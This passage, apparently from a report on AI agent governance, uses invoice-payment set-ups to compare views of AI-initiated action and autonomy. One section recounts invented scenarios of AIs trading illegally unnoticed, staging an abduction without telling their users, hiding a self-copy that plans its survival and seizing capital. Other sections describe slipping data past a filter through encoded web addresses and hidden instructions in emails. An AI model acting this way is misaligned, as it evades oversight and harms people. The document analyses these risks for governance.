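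The proposed test for a certificate is less convincing, because it measures how much help an agent needs, while the definition of autonomy concerns how much involvement the agent's designers have given the user. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and the agent is rated level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and then more help until it succeeds, and the least involvement it needs determines its level. An agent that pays invoices badly would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low level even if its owner ran it with no supervision.

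The six invoice set-ups fit the five roles unevenly.

| Set-up | Nearest role | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** A person asks for a draft and sends it | Operator | The fit is good. |
| **B.** A person asks for one payment and confirms it | Approver | The person also chose the payment, as an operator would. |
| **C.** A person asks for the month's payments and confirms none | Observer | If the person can correct a single payment, the role is more active than an observer's. |
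| **D.** An email starts the agent, which waits for approval | Approver | The approver didn't request the run. |
| **E.** An email starts the agent, which pays anything under £500 | Observer below £500, approver above it | One set-up has two levels, and nobody requested the run. |
| **F.** The agent decides when to look and what to do | Observer | C has the same level, although in F the agent also fills in the aims. |

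On this scale, A is lowest, B and D share a higher level, and C and F share the highest with most of E. The order depends on approval, not on the trigger. None of them fits the collaborator or consultant role, probably because paying an invoice involves much less planning than writing a research report.

D and E fit poorly because Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In D, the employee who wrote the standing instruction may have left the firm, and the approver may never have seen the instruction. The supplier's invoice is the closest thing to a request, but the supplier should not approve its own payment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang could fix this by defining the user as the person who supervises the run. The five roles would then work for D and E, but the scale would still not record who started the agent.

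A scale can record this. *Defining AI Agents* includes one by Morris and colleagues (2023). At level 2, the AI is a "consultant" with a substantive role, "but only when invoked by a human". The description of level 3, where the AI is an equal collaborator, omits that condition. If the omission is deliberate, the AI no longer needs a human's request from level 3 onward, well before full autonomy.

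### Agency as a profile

Another group of researchers grades agents on several properties at once. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.
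- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

These four characteristics separate some of the set-ups that the five roles group together. F's instruction, "keep supplier accounts in order", is vaguer than C's, "pay the month's invoices", so F scores higher on underspecification and probably on planning. C scores higher than D on directness because nobody checks the payments in C. But if an email, rather than the employee's request, led the agent in C to pay the same invoices in the same way, all four scores could stay the same.

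Shavit and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI took a similar approach in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They grade a system by the complexity of its goals and environment, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work with limited supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems by autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. They combine the grades into an "agentic profile" and argue that each dimension raises its own governance questions. A narrow assistant and a general-purpose agent can therefore require different controls, even if both run without supervision.

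An agent's environment also matters. VentureBeat describes a NIST framework that assesses drones and industrial robots by their independence from humans and the difficulty of their tasks and surroundings. By those measures, an agent that sorts files in one folder is less autonomous than one doing a complex job across the open internet, even if nobody supervises either.

A profile that rates each property separately describes an agent better than a single number does, but it weakens the idea that one system always has more agency than another. Suppose one agent has a vague goal and needs approval for every action, while another has precise instructions and needs no approval. Neither has more agency overall unless someone decides how much each property counts. A defender of the scale can accept this and match controls to each property, such as tighter spending limits for agents that affect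 the world directly and closer review of plans for agents with vague goals. On this view, the move to AI-initiated action is one of several gradual changes, and it may not be the most important.

### Small steps from A to F

The main argument for the scale view is that a firm can get from the chatbot in A to the agent in F through small changes alone.

- From A to B, the employee stops sending the payment and starts confirming it. The employee looks at the same details and makes nearly the same decision.
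- From B to C, the agent asks for confirmation of every payment, then of the month's list as a whole, then only of payments to new suppliers, and finally of none.
- From C to D, the employee's request covers the invoices already in the mailbox, then any that arrive today, then any that arrive this week, and finally any that arrive until further notice. The firm also restores the approval step, which makes the agent less autonomous.
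- From D to E, the firm drops the approval step for payments under £1, then under £5, and eventually under £500.
- From E to F, the instruction loosens from "pay anything under £500" to "pay whatever looks right, within the budget" and then to "keep supplier accounts in order".

No single change seems large enough to justify a different kind of rule. If none is, then on this argument there is no point between A and F where such a rule should start. F has far more autonomy than A, but the difference is still one of degree.

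The change from C to D most directly affects who starts a run. Suppose an employee asks the agent at 9:00 to pay any invoice that arrives, and one arrives at 9:10. The email starts the run, so the payment is technically AI-initiated. But the employee gave the instruction only ten minutes earlier and presumably still has it in mind, so it is hard to see why the rules should differ from those for an invoice that was already in the mailbox. If the same instruction is still running three years later, the employee may have forgotten it. The employee's attention has faded gradually over those years, whereas the payments became technically AI-initiated on the first morning.

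Feng, McDonald and Zhang give an example of neighbouring levels that differ little. Some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a risk threshold. An agent that can earn money alone would cross it, and one that needs a person's approval to succeed would not. But if that approval takes only a single click, the two agents carry similar risks.

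A related argument from debates about AI risk uses four imagined systems, all set in 2028, to blur the line between people misusing an AI and an AI acting for itself:

- A firm tells a trading model to use only the funds it has been given. The model makes a profit partly by trading illegally ahead of the firm's customers, which the people who occasionally review its trades don't notice.
- A criminal group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It asks a system to develop a plan and present it before carrying it out. The system comes up with the idea of kidnapping an official and, to check that this would work, arranges a trial abduction of someone else without telling the group. The group rejects the plan and shuts the system down, leaving the victim locked in a room.
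- Testers at a laboratory ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It hides a copy that starts running days later, when it detects an internet connection, and then makes plans for its own survival.
- Developers tell a system to choose its own goals. It does, and eventually controls almost all the capital on Earth.

The systems look increasingly independent, but each is still following an instruction from people. Even the system that chooses its own goals is doing what its developers asked. In the laboratory case, an event starts the harmful run, but the run still happens largely because of the testers' request. These cases make it hard to say where misuse ends and autonomy begins. However, they are invented, and their author could choose details that blur the line. They also don't show that the systems are equally dangerous or that the same precautions would work for all of them.

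### When small steps add up

The continuum argument resembles the sorites, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain from a heap seems always to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is false even though every step looks harmless. A defender of the threshold can argue that the continuum argument about the invoice agents fails in the same way. In A, an employee decides on every payment, while in F, a payment can leave the account without anyone at the firm knowing it was due. That could be a difference in kind even if nobody can locate the boundary.

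Some of the steps are also less gradual than they look. If a clerk doesn't respond to a proposed payment, the system withholds it at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale but sends it at level 6 once the veto period ends. A longer veto period doesn't remove this difference. The trigger for any given run isn't a matter of degree either, since a person's message either started it or didn't.

Numbered levels are also categories. A regulator who requires an audit at level 5 but not at level 4 has created a threshold, whatever the theory behind the numbers. Researchers who use graded definitions need a cut-off too. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which predates the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, adopted the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues and included systems that showed a combination of them "to some significant degree".

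The scale view has a reasonable answer to most of this. Its defenders can admit that the continuum argument doesn't make A and F alike, and that a large difference of degree can justify very different treatment. They deny that the systems themselves reveal one correct place for the line. Levels are conventions that people adopt for a purpose, as carmakers and regulators do with the levels of driving automation. A firm could require approval for payments over £500 and emails to journalists but not for moving a meeting, and it could change those limits as it learned more. The proposed autonomy certificates would work this way, because the highest permitted level would depend on the agent and its environment.

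The answer to the point about silence only partly succeeds. A clerk who checks every payment during a week-long veto period may catch as many mistakes as a clerk who has to approve each one, and an approver who clicks without reading catches none. A definite change in the mechanism can therefore make little difference to the results. But this depends on somebody paying attention. When nobody is, the payment goes through under a veto period but not under an approval step. That is a good reason for a rule meant to protect people from inattention to treat the two designs differently, even if they are next to each other on the scale.

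One can accept a scale and still want strict rules at the top of it. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people rise as users hand over more control, and they oppose building the most autonomous systems at all. They use a scale from the AI company Hugging Face, which VentureBeat presents as zero to four stars. A model with no stars has no effect on what the program does next. With one star, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. With two, it chooses a tool and how to use it, and with three, it decides whether the program runs another step. A four-star system can write and run new code that goes beyond the tools it was given.

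That top grade does not depend on who starts the run. A coding agent may qualify for four stars even when a developer requests each task, while the invoice agent in F would have three if it used only the payment tools the firm provided. *Defining AI Agents*, citing Jovanović and Campbell (2025), says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face description, since coding agents now routinely write and run their own programs. The reach of a ban on "full autonomy" would therefore depend heavily on whose scale lawmakers used. On the Hugging Face scale, the ban could cover the developer's agent but not the one in F.

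## The case that who starts the action is the wrong measure

Supporters of a threshold and supporters of a scale both place agents along a single line, but they disagree about whether the line has a break. A third group thinks using a single line is the mistake. What an agent may do, how much it does alone and who answers for the result can vary separately, and changing what starts the action needn't change any of them.

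Even people who study initiative treat it as one variable among several. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) separates three decisions in designing an agent that acts unasked: what work it should pursue, when it should start and how far it should go. *From Fear to Framework*, which summarises research published in the journal AI and Ethics, lists four questions about any division of work between people and AI. The first is who starts the process. The others are what people have delegated, who can review or intervene, and who remains answerable.

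### Doubts about levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy to guide the design of drones and other unmanned vehicles. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels. Sheridan had intended the original levels to describe who was doing what at a given moment, but developers were treating them as stages for vehicles to advance through. The task force pointed out that a vehicle performs many functions at once, each with its own division of work. A drone may follow a planned route by itself while an operator chooses where to point its camera, which puts it at two levels at the same time.

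The task force also did not use initiative as the test of autonomy. Planning software can produce better plans than people, but few people would say it takes the initiative. A system that monitors a vehicle's condition may reroute signals on its own initiative without finding the best solution. The task force called both capabilities autonomous because people had delegated them to a machine. By that definition, even the chatbot in set-up A has an autonomous capability when it extracts the amount from an invoice, so the useful question is which functions the firm has delegated.

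This criticism only partly undermines the scale view, because the task force objected to discrete levels but still described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision. It also wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and it judged levels by whether they helped engineers and programme managers, whereas a regulator would use them to decide which agents to audit.

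Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, argued that "autonomy" covers two properties: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A failure would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers controlled them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

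A single scale can't show either error, because each is a mismatch between two quantities. The firm in set-up E, where the agent pays small invoices without approval, over-trusts the agent if it often misreads them. The firm in set-up D, where a person approves every payment, may under-rely on the agent if it almost never misreads them. An email starts the run in both cases, so knowing what started it doesn't reveal which firm has made a mistake. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that a thermostat is both self-sufficient and self-directed within its very limited task. It turns on the heating unasked all winter, yet hardly anyone would want special rules for it.

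Levels of autonomy are still used despite these objections. *Defining AI Agents* includes a table of five levels, from "restricted" to "full" autonomy. But *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study, adopts Bradshaw and colleagues' opposing view that autonomy is continuous and has several dimensions.

### Three measurements and movable cut-offs

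Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, offer a replacement for fixed levels that they call dimensional governance. They would measure every system on three dimensions:

- Decision authority is how far the AI, as opposed to a person, has the right to decide.
- Process autonomy is how independently the system operates.
- Accountability configuration is who is responsible when something goes wrong.

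A regulator or company would track a system's position on each dimension, set cut-offs that determine which requirements apply, and move the cut-offs as evidence accumulates. Engin and Hand would keep categories such as "high-risk". They suggest that the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act could set baseline requirements, and the measurements could determine how much oversight a system needs within its tier.

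They illustrate this with an AI system for dispatching emergency services. When a city first deploys it, human dispatchers make most of the decisions and are clearly responsible for them. As the city expands its use, the system does more on its own in real time, and responsibility spreads among the dispatchers, the developers and the city's managers. The system has moved on all three dimensions, but its official category may not have changed. What starts the process may not have changed either, since someone presumably still calls to report an emergency. The example is only a sketch and gives no scores, but it shows how a city could lose track of who is deciding while the trigger stays the same.

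Engin and Hand propose a different response at each of several cut-offs. When people stop verifying individual outputs and begin to delegate, the organisation should audit samples statistically and improve its handling of exceptions. When a system that used to supply information begins to exercise authority, people need stronger powers to override it and formal rules about who is accountable. This second change can happen without anyone deciding on it. They cite credit-scoring software that firms had classed as decision support, but which gained authority in practice as human reviewers increasingly deferred to it. The same could happen in D if the approver got used to agreeing with the agent.

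Credit scoring is also their main model for how the cut-offs should work. A lender scores borrowers on a continuous scale and lends to those above some point. It may lower that point when the economy is growing and raise it in a downturn, without changing the scale. Hand's earlier work with Kelly and Adams showed that lenders can also adjust the definition of a "good" customer, for example by using a definition that is slightly less ideal in concept but easier to predict.

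Body mass index combines height and weight into one number, and doctors use cut-offs of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". Like a drink-driving limit, the cut-off at 30 is useful even though nothing in the body changes abruptly there. The lending example is less reassuring about who should move the line, because it is not clear that safety regulators should copy the habit of relaxing standards in good times.

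Engin and Hand warn against moving the cut-offs too often. They compare the problem to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too complex fits random noise. Rigid rules can likewise miss an important change in a system, while oversensitive rules react to minor fluctuations and leave firms unsure of their obligations. Engin and Hand write that the aim is "optimising adaptability, not maximising it". Instead of a permanent classification, a firm would have the current measurements, the current cut-offs and a published process for changing them. This gives some certainty, but a firm buying an invoice agent for five years would still not know which rules will apply in the third year.

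### One check for every effect

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, would put controls at the point where a system affects the world. Every such system has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover. Different teams usually set the two boundaries, so they rarely match. The rules miss some actions the system can take, and McCann uses the word "theater" for rules that govern actions it can't take.

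For example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. If the agent retrieves sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens that address in the browser, the data leaves the organisation without passing through the filter. The filter also searches email subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any.

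McCann proposes separating computing from acting. The agent's code can calculate anything but cannot act directly on the outside world. It can only issue a directive, a structured description of the effect it requests, such as a payment of £400 to a named supplier. A single gate checks whether the source of each directive has the necessary trust level and permissions, then performs the effect or blocks it. The gate makes no exceptions, so it checks a payment whether an employee or an email started the run.

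The argument for this design draws on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. McCann concludes that nobody can build a general test for whether a program will ever break a policy. The gate avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It checks one directive at a time for the required permission, which a computer can do easily.

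McCann also argues that monitoring most of an agent's actions isn't enough, because risk builds up over repeated actions much as it does over the handoffs in the Indian refund system. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one action escapes it is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. The calculation assumes that each action independently has the same chance of escaping, which wouldn't be true of an agent that uses one monitored payment tool all day. But it shows why a small gap in coverage matters more for an agent than for a person who acts a few times a day. On McCann's own system, the gate added no measurable delay to a typical operation, whereas a human approver would take at least seconds.

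The gate guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the check is good. McCann acknowledges that a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy. If the policy permits any payment under £500, the gate will let through a thousand fraudulent payments of £499. It could also let through the web address in McCann's example if it checked only whether the agent had permission to browse. To stop the leak, somebody would have to write a rule about sending data out after a database query. Most existing agent frameworks would also need rebuilding, because they let programs act on the world directly.

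A universal check doesn't make the trigger irrelevant either. A policy could require a person to confirm a directive when an email started the run, but not when an employee did. Claude Code already makes this kind of distinction when a scheduled task publishes a web page. McCann's proposal settles which effects need a check, but policy writers must still decide whether the trigger should affect the check's result.

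### Doing the work and steering it

*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) distinguishes performing a task from governing it. Governing includes setting the goal and the criteria for success, choosing the next step, deciding when to stop and making the final judgement. A person can keep these decisions while an AI does nearly all the work, or do much of the work while accepting the AI's account of the problem and its standard for a good answer.

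Ru writes about human thinking, not the regulation of agents, and others have yet to test the hypotheses that make up the framework. The framework still helps to separate the invoice set-ups. In C, an employee asks for the month's payments and the agent makes them without confirming. The employee has delegated the work but has chosen the goal and a natural stopping point, the last invoice of the month. In E, a person has set the goal and the £500 criterion, and the agent decides whether each invoice meets it. In F, the agent also selects particular aims and decides what to do next. On this measure, the largest change is from E to F, although an email already starts the run in E.

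Approval doesn't guarantee that a person is directing the action, either. In B, the agent may tell the employee that a payment "matches the original order" and ask for confirmation. If the employee accepts that as the right test and never asks whether the goods arrived, the agent has supplied the criterion for the employee's decision.

The trigger matters a little more for stopping points than for the rest of Ru's distinction. C ends when the agent has paid the month's invoices. Each run in E ends too, but new runs continue until someone withdraws the standing instruction. A firm that replaces requests with an email trigger therefore needs someone to decide when to end the arrangement, whereas the employee in C ends it by not asking again.

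### Three views of C, D and E

Applying these measures to the invoice agents produces several different orders.

| What the rule measures | Which set-ups need the most control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger** (threshold view) | D and E equally; the rule doesn't cover C | An email starts D and E, while an employee starts C. |
| **The user's role** (scale view) | C and most of E, then D | Nobody approves the payments in C or the small ones in E. |
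| **Decision authority** | C, then E, then D | The agent decides on every payment in C, only those under £500 in E, and none in D. |
| **Process autonomy** | E; C and D are hard to order | E can run from email to payment without anyone. C needs a request first and D an approval afterwards. |
| **Accountability** | E, then D, then C | In C, an employee has just asked for the payments. D has an approver. In E, whoever wrote the £500 rule may have left the firm. |
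| **The effect** | It depends on the payment | A £400 payment gets the same check in all three, and a £4,000 payment could get a stricter one. |

The measures other than the trigger rank the set-ups differently overall, and their supporters wouldn't expect them to match. A firm mainly worried about large mistakes should look at C first, because it doesn't limit the size of a payment. A firm worried about finding someone to answer for a mistake should start with E. Only the trigger ranks D and E equally, even though a person approves every payment in one and no small payment in the other.

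### Who chooses the cut-offs

Cut-offs on a continuous measure are thresholds that someone has to choose, just as numbered levels are. The choice can affect many people. Engin and Hand note that changes to the diagnostic thresholds for autism in 1987 and 1994 directly influenced how many people received a diagnosis. Dimensional governance therefore still requires awkward bright lines, but it gives regulators a reason to explain where they drew them and a procedure for moving them.

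The comparisons with lending and medicine also make measurement look easier than it is. Height and weight have agreed units, and a lender can later check its scores against who repaid. Accountability has no agreed unit, and it isn't obvious what later event would prove an accountability score wrong. Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital could track shifts in authority by recording how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. A falling rate might mean that clinicians have stopped thinking for themselves or that the system has improved. Engin and Hand acknowledge that measurement is difficult but call it a matter of refinement, which seems optimistic for at least this dimension.

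A log can show definitively whether a person's message started a run. It can also show whether a payment waited for approval, how large it was and which account it went to. All of these are easier to measure than accountability, which is a good reason to base a rule on any of them rather than on an accountability score, but not a reason to choose the trigger over the others.

In some cases, Engin and Hand themselves want a fixed limit. Their companion paper, *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), argues that certain functions of governance must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. Evidence that a system performs well could justify moving a cut-off for process autonomy, but not handing over one of these functions.

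People may also discover some dividing lines instead of choosing them. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) models groups of people and AI systems mathematically. In the model, if people review the AI's outputs before acting and the AI receives no feedback from them in the same round of decisions, responsibility can always be divided among the participants, however autonomous the AI is. If the AI adapts to people's responses, this works only while the group's combined autonomy stays below a certain limit. The limit is sharp, but it depends on feedback as well as autonomy. It could even make D harder to govern than E, if the agent in D revised and resubmitted each rejected payment. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and few managers would accept it as a reason to remove the approver.

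### When nobody is watching

A defender of the threshold can argue that the trigger may still matter, because a request means somebody knows a run is about to happen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. A firm can audit C and E equally well the next day, but someone can monitor or steer a run only if they know it is happening.

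Critics of the trigger can reply that a rule should then measure attention directly, because the employee in C may go to lunch as soon as the agent starts, and a firm could pay a clerk to watch E around the clock. *Behind the Paper*, an essay by the researcher behind *From Fear to Framework*, argues more broadly that a system's apparent initiative matters less than whether institutions can structure delegation responsibly. The reply is sound in principle, but attention is hard to record. If people usually give less attention to runs they didn't start, the trigger could be a reasonable substitute for measuring it directly. That assumption needs evidence, and it may hold differently for a firm that reviews its agents daily and one that has forgotten about them.

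Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, gives another reason to care about how an action begins. Before an agent can work out what to do and how, something has to determine whether it should act. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. In the paper's example, a personal assistant notices three things within a short time: an urgent alarm from the user's workplace, several texts from relatives about something happening at school, and signs that the user has been sitting still for too long. The alarm should come first, unless the texts report that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant that interrupts three times, or leads with the wrong item, has noticed everything and used its tools correctly but misjudged what deserved attention.

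This makes how an action starts important, but it doesn't support a line between C and D. Like *Proactive Service Agents*, Ferreira draws the line at the system's own judgement, and groups schedules and events with user requests as things that activate an agent from outside. Among the invoice agents, only F starts acting on its own judgement. Ferreira also holds that whom an agent answers to depends on its mandate rather than its initiative. The mandate is an authorisation that defines what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it.

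The activation problem also shows a gap in any scheme that checks only effects. Suppose the agent in F overlooks a supplier's final demand and the supplier stops deliveries. The agent issued no directive, so McCann's gate has nothing to check. Ferreira wants agents to leave a traceable record when they hold back as well as when they act. In D and E, a manager could find the failure by comparing the invoices that arrived with the payments the agent prepared or made. In F, the agent decides when to look at the accounts, so the record might be the only way to tell whether it considered the demand and decided to wait, or never looked.

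## What changes in the machinery when no person gives the prompt

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, users had to start every task. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the agent's team, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, one member said that a future version should also do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". By September 2026, OpenAI had a product that did so, made mostly of parts that were already familiar.

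If the invoice agent runs without a prompt, it goes through these steps:

1. A trigger fires. The clock reaches 7:00, say, or an email arrives.
2. A program gathers text for the model to read. This includes the standing instruction, any details of the event, and recent data such as unread mail or the latest ledger entries.
3. The model reads the text and either asks for a tool or reports that nothing needs doing.
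4. If the model asks for a tool, the agent loop runs it and returns the result, as in any other run.
5. Before an action takes effect outside the system, the program may hold it until a person or a classifier has approved it.
6. The run ends, with or without a message to the user, and the program waits for the next trigger.

The trigger is the oldest part of the machinery. Unix computers have run programs at set times since the 1970s, and mail filters have long reacted to incoming messages. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes an event-triggered task as a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For example, a task can start when a Gmail message arrives from a particular sender, or when someone posts in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Although the technique is old, OpenAI treats it as needing its own permission. On plans for large organisations, members can't create event-triggered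 tasks until an administrator allows them.

Another OpenAI feature comes close to a controlled comparison. After ChatGPT agent finishes a task, the user can schedule it to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, according to an OpenAI help page. The first run is human-initiated and the next is AI-initiated, but the prompt, model and tools can all stay the same. By the next run, the data may have changed and the user may be asleep. These differences in circumstances can matter a great deal, but the machinery is the same.

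An event trigger changes more than a scheduled one does, because it changes whose words the model reads. In a chat, the newest text usually comes from the user. When an email starts the agent, the newest text comes from the sender, who may be a stranger, and the owner's instruction may be months old. The hidden instruction in the Indian refund case would have worked even if an official had started the run. But an event trigger also lets an attacker choose when the run happens and repeat it by sending another email. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe defences against hidden instructions in their agents, and a firm can also reduce the risk by restricting whose emails may start a run.

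The model's decision about whether anything needs doing is a better candidate for something new. A chatbot normally answers every message, if only to refuse, but a scheduled run can end without a message to the user. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, ChatGPT's scheduled research tasks search the web and connected apps but alert the user only when something changes. An ordinary program can watch one price by comparing two numbers, but to watch a competitor, the model has to judge which changes matter, and the user never hears about the ones it dismisses.

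### Dots, Duet and Muse

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that each Dot has a cloud computer with a browser and can work with more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Users give a Dot goals and define what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

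A user can message a Dot as they would a chatbot. When the user isn't working with it, the Dot does what OpenAI calls proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which says a Dot "looks for ways to help in the background" by reading the connected apps with read-only tools. These tools prevent the Dot from changing anything in the apps, such as by sending or deleting an email, but they don't limit what it can learn about its owner.

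Actions that affect other people also need the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, an early tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published in December, describes a Dot noticing that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Purchases through Wallet, a payment feature in ChatGPT, need approval too, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

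In these examples, a Dot chooses what deserves attention, like the agent in invoice set-up F, and waits for approval before acting, like the agent in set-up D. F looks so different from a chatbot partly because it both finds its own work and acts on it without asking. OpenAI's design shows that a company can build an agent that finds its own work but still asks before acting.

An older OpenAI product, by contrast, can run the same task on a schedule. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with a team. The owner can require permission for sensitive steps such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. If the owner leaves that requirement off, the agent acts without a prompt or approval, but it does not find its own work.

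A Dot's access can also grow. Voorhees (2026) found in *OpenAI's Dots*, a review written in the first days after the launch, that a new Dot can access only its own virtual computer. It asks for permission to use other tools as the owner's tasks require them. Voorhees liked this pacing and became comfortable letting the Dot do more. Asking gradually seems better than asking for everything at the start, but an owner who connects a mailbox for one task has presumably also let the Dot read it during background research.

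Anthropic's Claude Duet, which opened as a research preview in October 2026, is similar. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026), it sends the user a short brief each morning, watches the connected apps during the day, and sends a message only when something needs attention. The morning brief runs on a timer, but the model chooses its contents. Anthropic states that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and that a classifier also approves its actions, to stop steps that the user "didn't ask for". That test is fairly clear when the user has given Duet a task. If Duet has found the work itself, there is no request to compare the step with, so the test has to rely on the user's standing permissions or on what the user says when Duet checks.

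Voorhees reports that a Muse, Meta's competing agent, can join a user's private network as a device of its own, while a Dot could connect to only one Mac at a time. This difference affects how much an agent can do once it is running, whatever started it.

### A tool that waits for an upload

Companies sometimes claim more initiative for their software than it has. In October 2025, the Bank of Singapore announced a tool that writes source-of-wealth reports, which explain where a client's money came from. The bank said the tool can "independently start tasks", but *Mind The Gap* points out that it starts when a relationship manager uploads documents. The manager presumably uploads them to get a report, so a person effectively starts the run.

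Osmond and Jego are right about the bank, and their point that software is inert until something triggers it also holds for set-up F. Something has to start the agent that keeps the supplier accounts in order, perhaps an hourly timer. But the timer explains much less in F than the upload does at the bank. The upload determines both when the tool runs and what it does, which is to write a report on that client. In D and E, an invoice's arrival likewise determines when the agent runs and most of what it does. The timer in F explains why the agent ran at 3:00, but not why it chased one supplier and left another alone. An auditor could use a list of the bank's triggers to work out which reports the tool had written, but the same list for F would show only when the agent ran.

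The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". One reply is that an agent can't go outside its programmed objective unless a developer has failed to control its access. This is persuasive for a tool with one job, but "keep supplier accounts in order" covers many jobs that nobody has listed. The agent in F might read a manager's emails to find out why a payment is late. If the firm connected that mailbox on purpose, the access controls have worked as designed, but the use may still surprise the firm. A developer could prevent it by narrowing the agent's access, but the agent would then find less work for itself.

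Their argument therefore shows that people set the limits in F, but not that a person chose the task. The model chose it, which a timer or a mail filter can't do. But a model can also choose the task in a run that a person starts. An employee could tell the agent, "Look through the supplier accounts and deal with anything that needs it," and the model would choose the task in much the same way as in F. The Friday report, by contrast, runs unprompted and leaves the model no choice of task. The trigger and the choice of task can therefore change separately.

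### Reacting and taking the initiative

Computer scientists distinguished reacting from taking the initiative long before language models. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties of an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. A reactive agent perceives its surroundings and responds promptly when they change. A proactive agent also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings expected a single agent to do both.

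By these definitions, the agents in D and E are mainly reactive because they respond when an invoice arrives, even though no person asks them to start. Suppose a supplier usually sends a statement on the first of the month, but one month it doesn't. The agent in E has no event to respond to. The agent in F, which has a goal and checks the accounts from time to time, can notice that the statement is missing and write to the supplier.

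However, a programmer could produce the same behaviour with a rule to write to the supplier if no statement has arrived by the fifth. An observer who saw only the letter couldn't tell whether it came from a rule or a model pursuing a goal. The goal still covers cases nobody thought to write a rule for, but whether a particular action counts as initiative seems to depend partly on how someone describes the system.

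Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, built this dependence into their definition. They describe a system at a "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of features to observe, and call it autonomous at that level if it can change its state without an outside stimulus. The same system may therefore be autonomous at one level and not at another. A Dot's owner sees only the conversation, so when a message arrives at 7:00 that nothing in the conversation prompted, the Dot has acted autonomously at that level. An engineer who can see the timer and the saved instruction sees a program responding to an input.

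The manager's and the engineer's descriptions are both correct, but some claims of autonomy are false under either one. The bank's claim that its tool starts tasks independently is an example, because the tool responds to an upload that the manager can see as well as the engineer.

For Floridi and Sanders, the right level depends on the purpose of the description. A regulator may want to know whether anyone at the firm had a chance to think before a run began. It would then look only at what the firm's staff did, and wouldn't count the timer or the supplier's email as a request. At this level, D, E and F start by themselves, while A, B and C don't. This gives the threshold view a precise definition of AI-initiated action and a reason for choosing it. But a thermostat also starts by itself at this level, so a regulator can use the definition to identify runs that nobody requested, but not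 to decide which of them need special rules.

### Acting, asking or waiting

According to Anthropic, Duet is supposed to judge "what needs you, what can wait, and when to check with you first". Horvitz (1999) worked on a similar problem at Microsoft. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or prepare the appointment. LookOut already had an event trigger and judged whether anything needed doing, though only for one kind of task.

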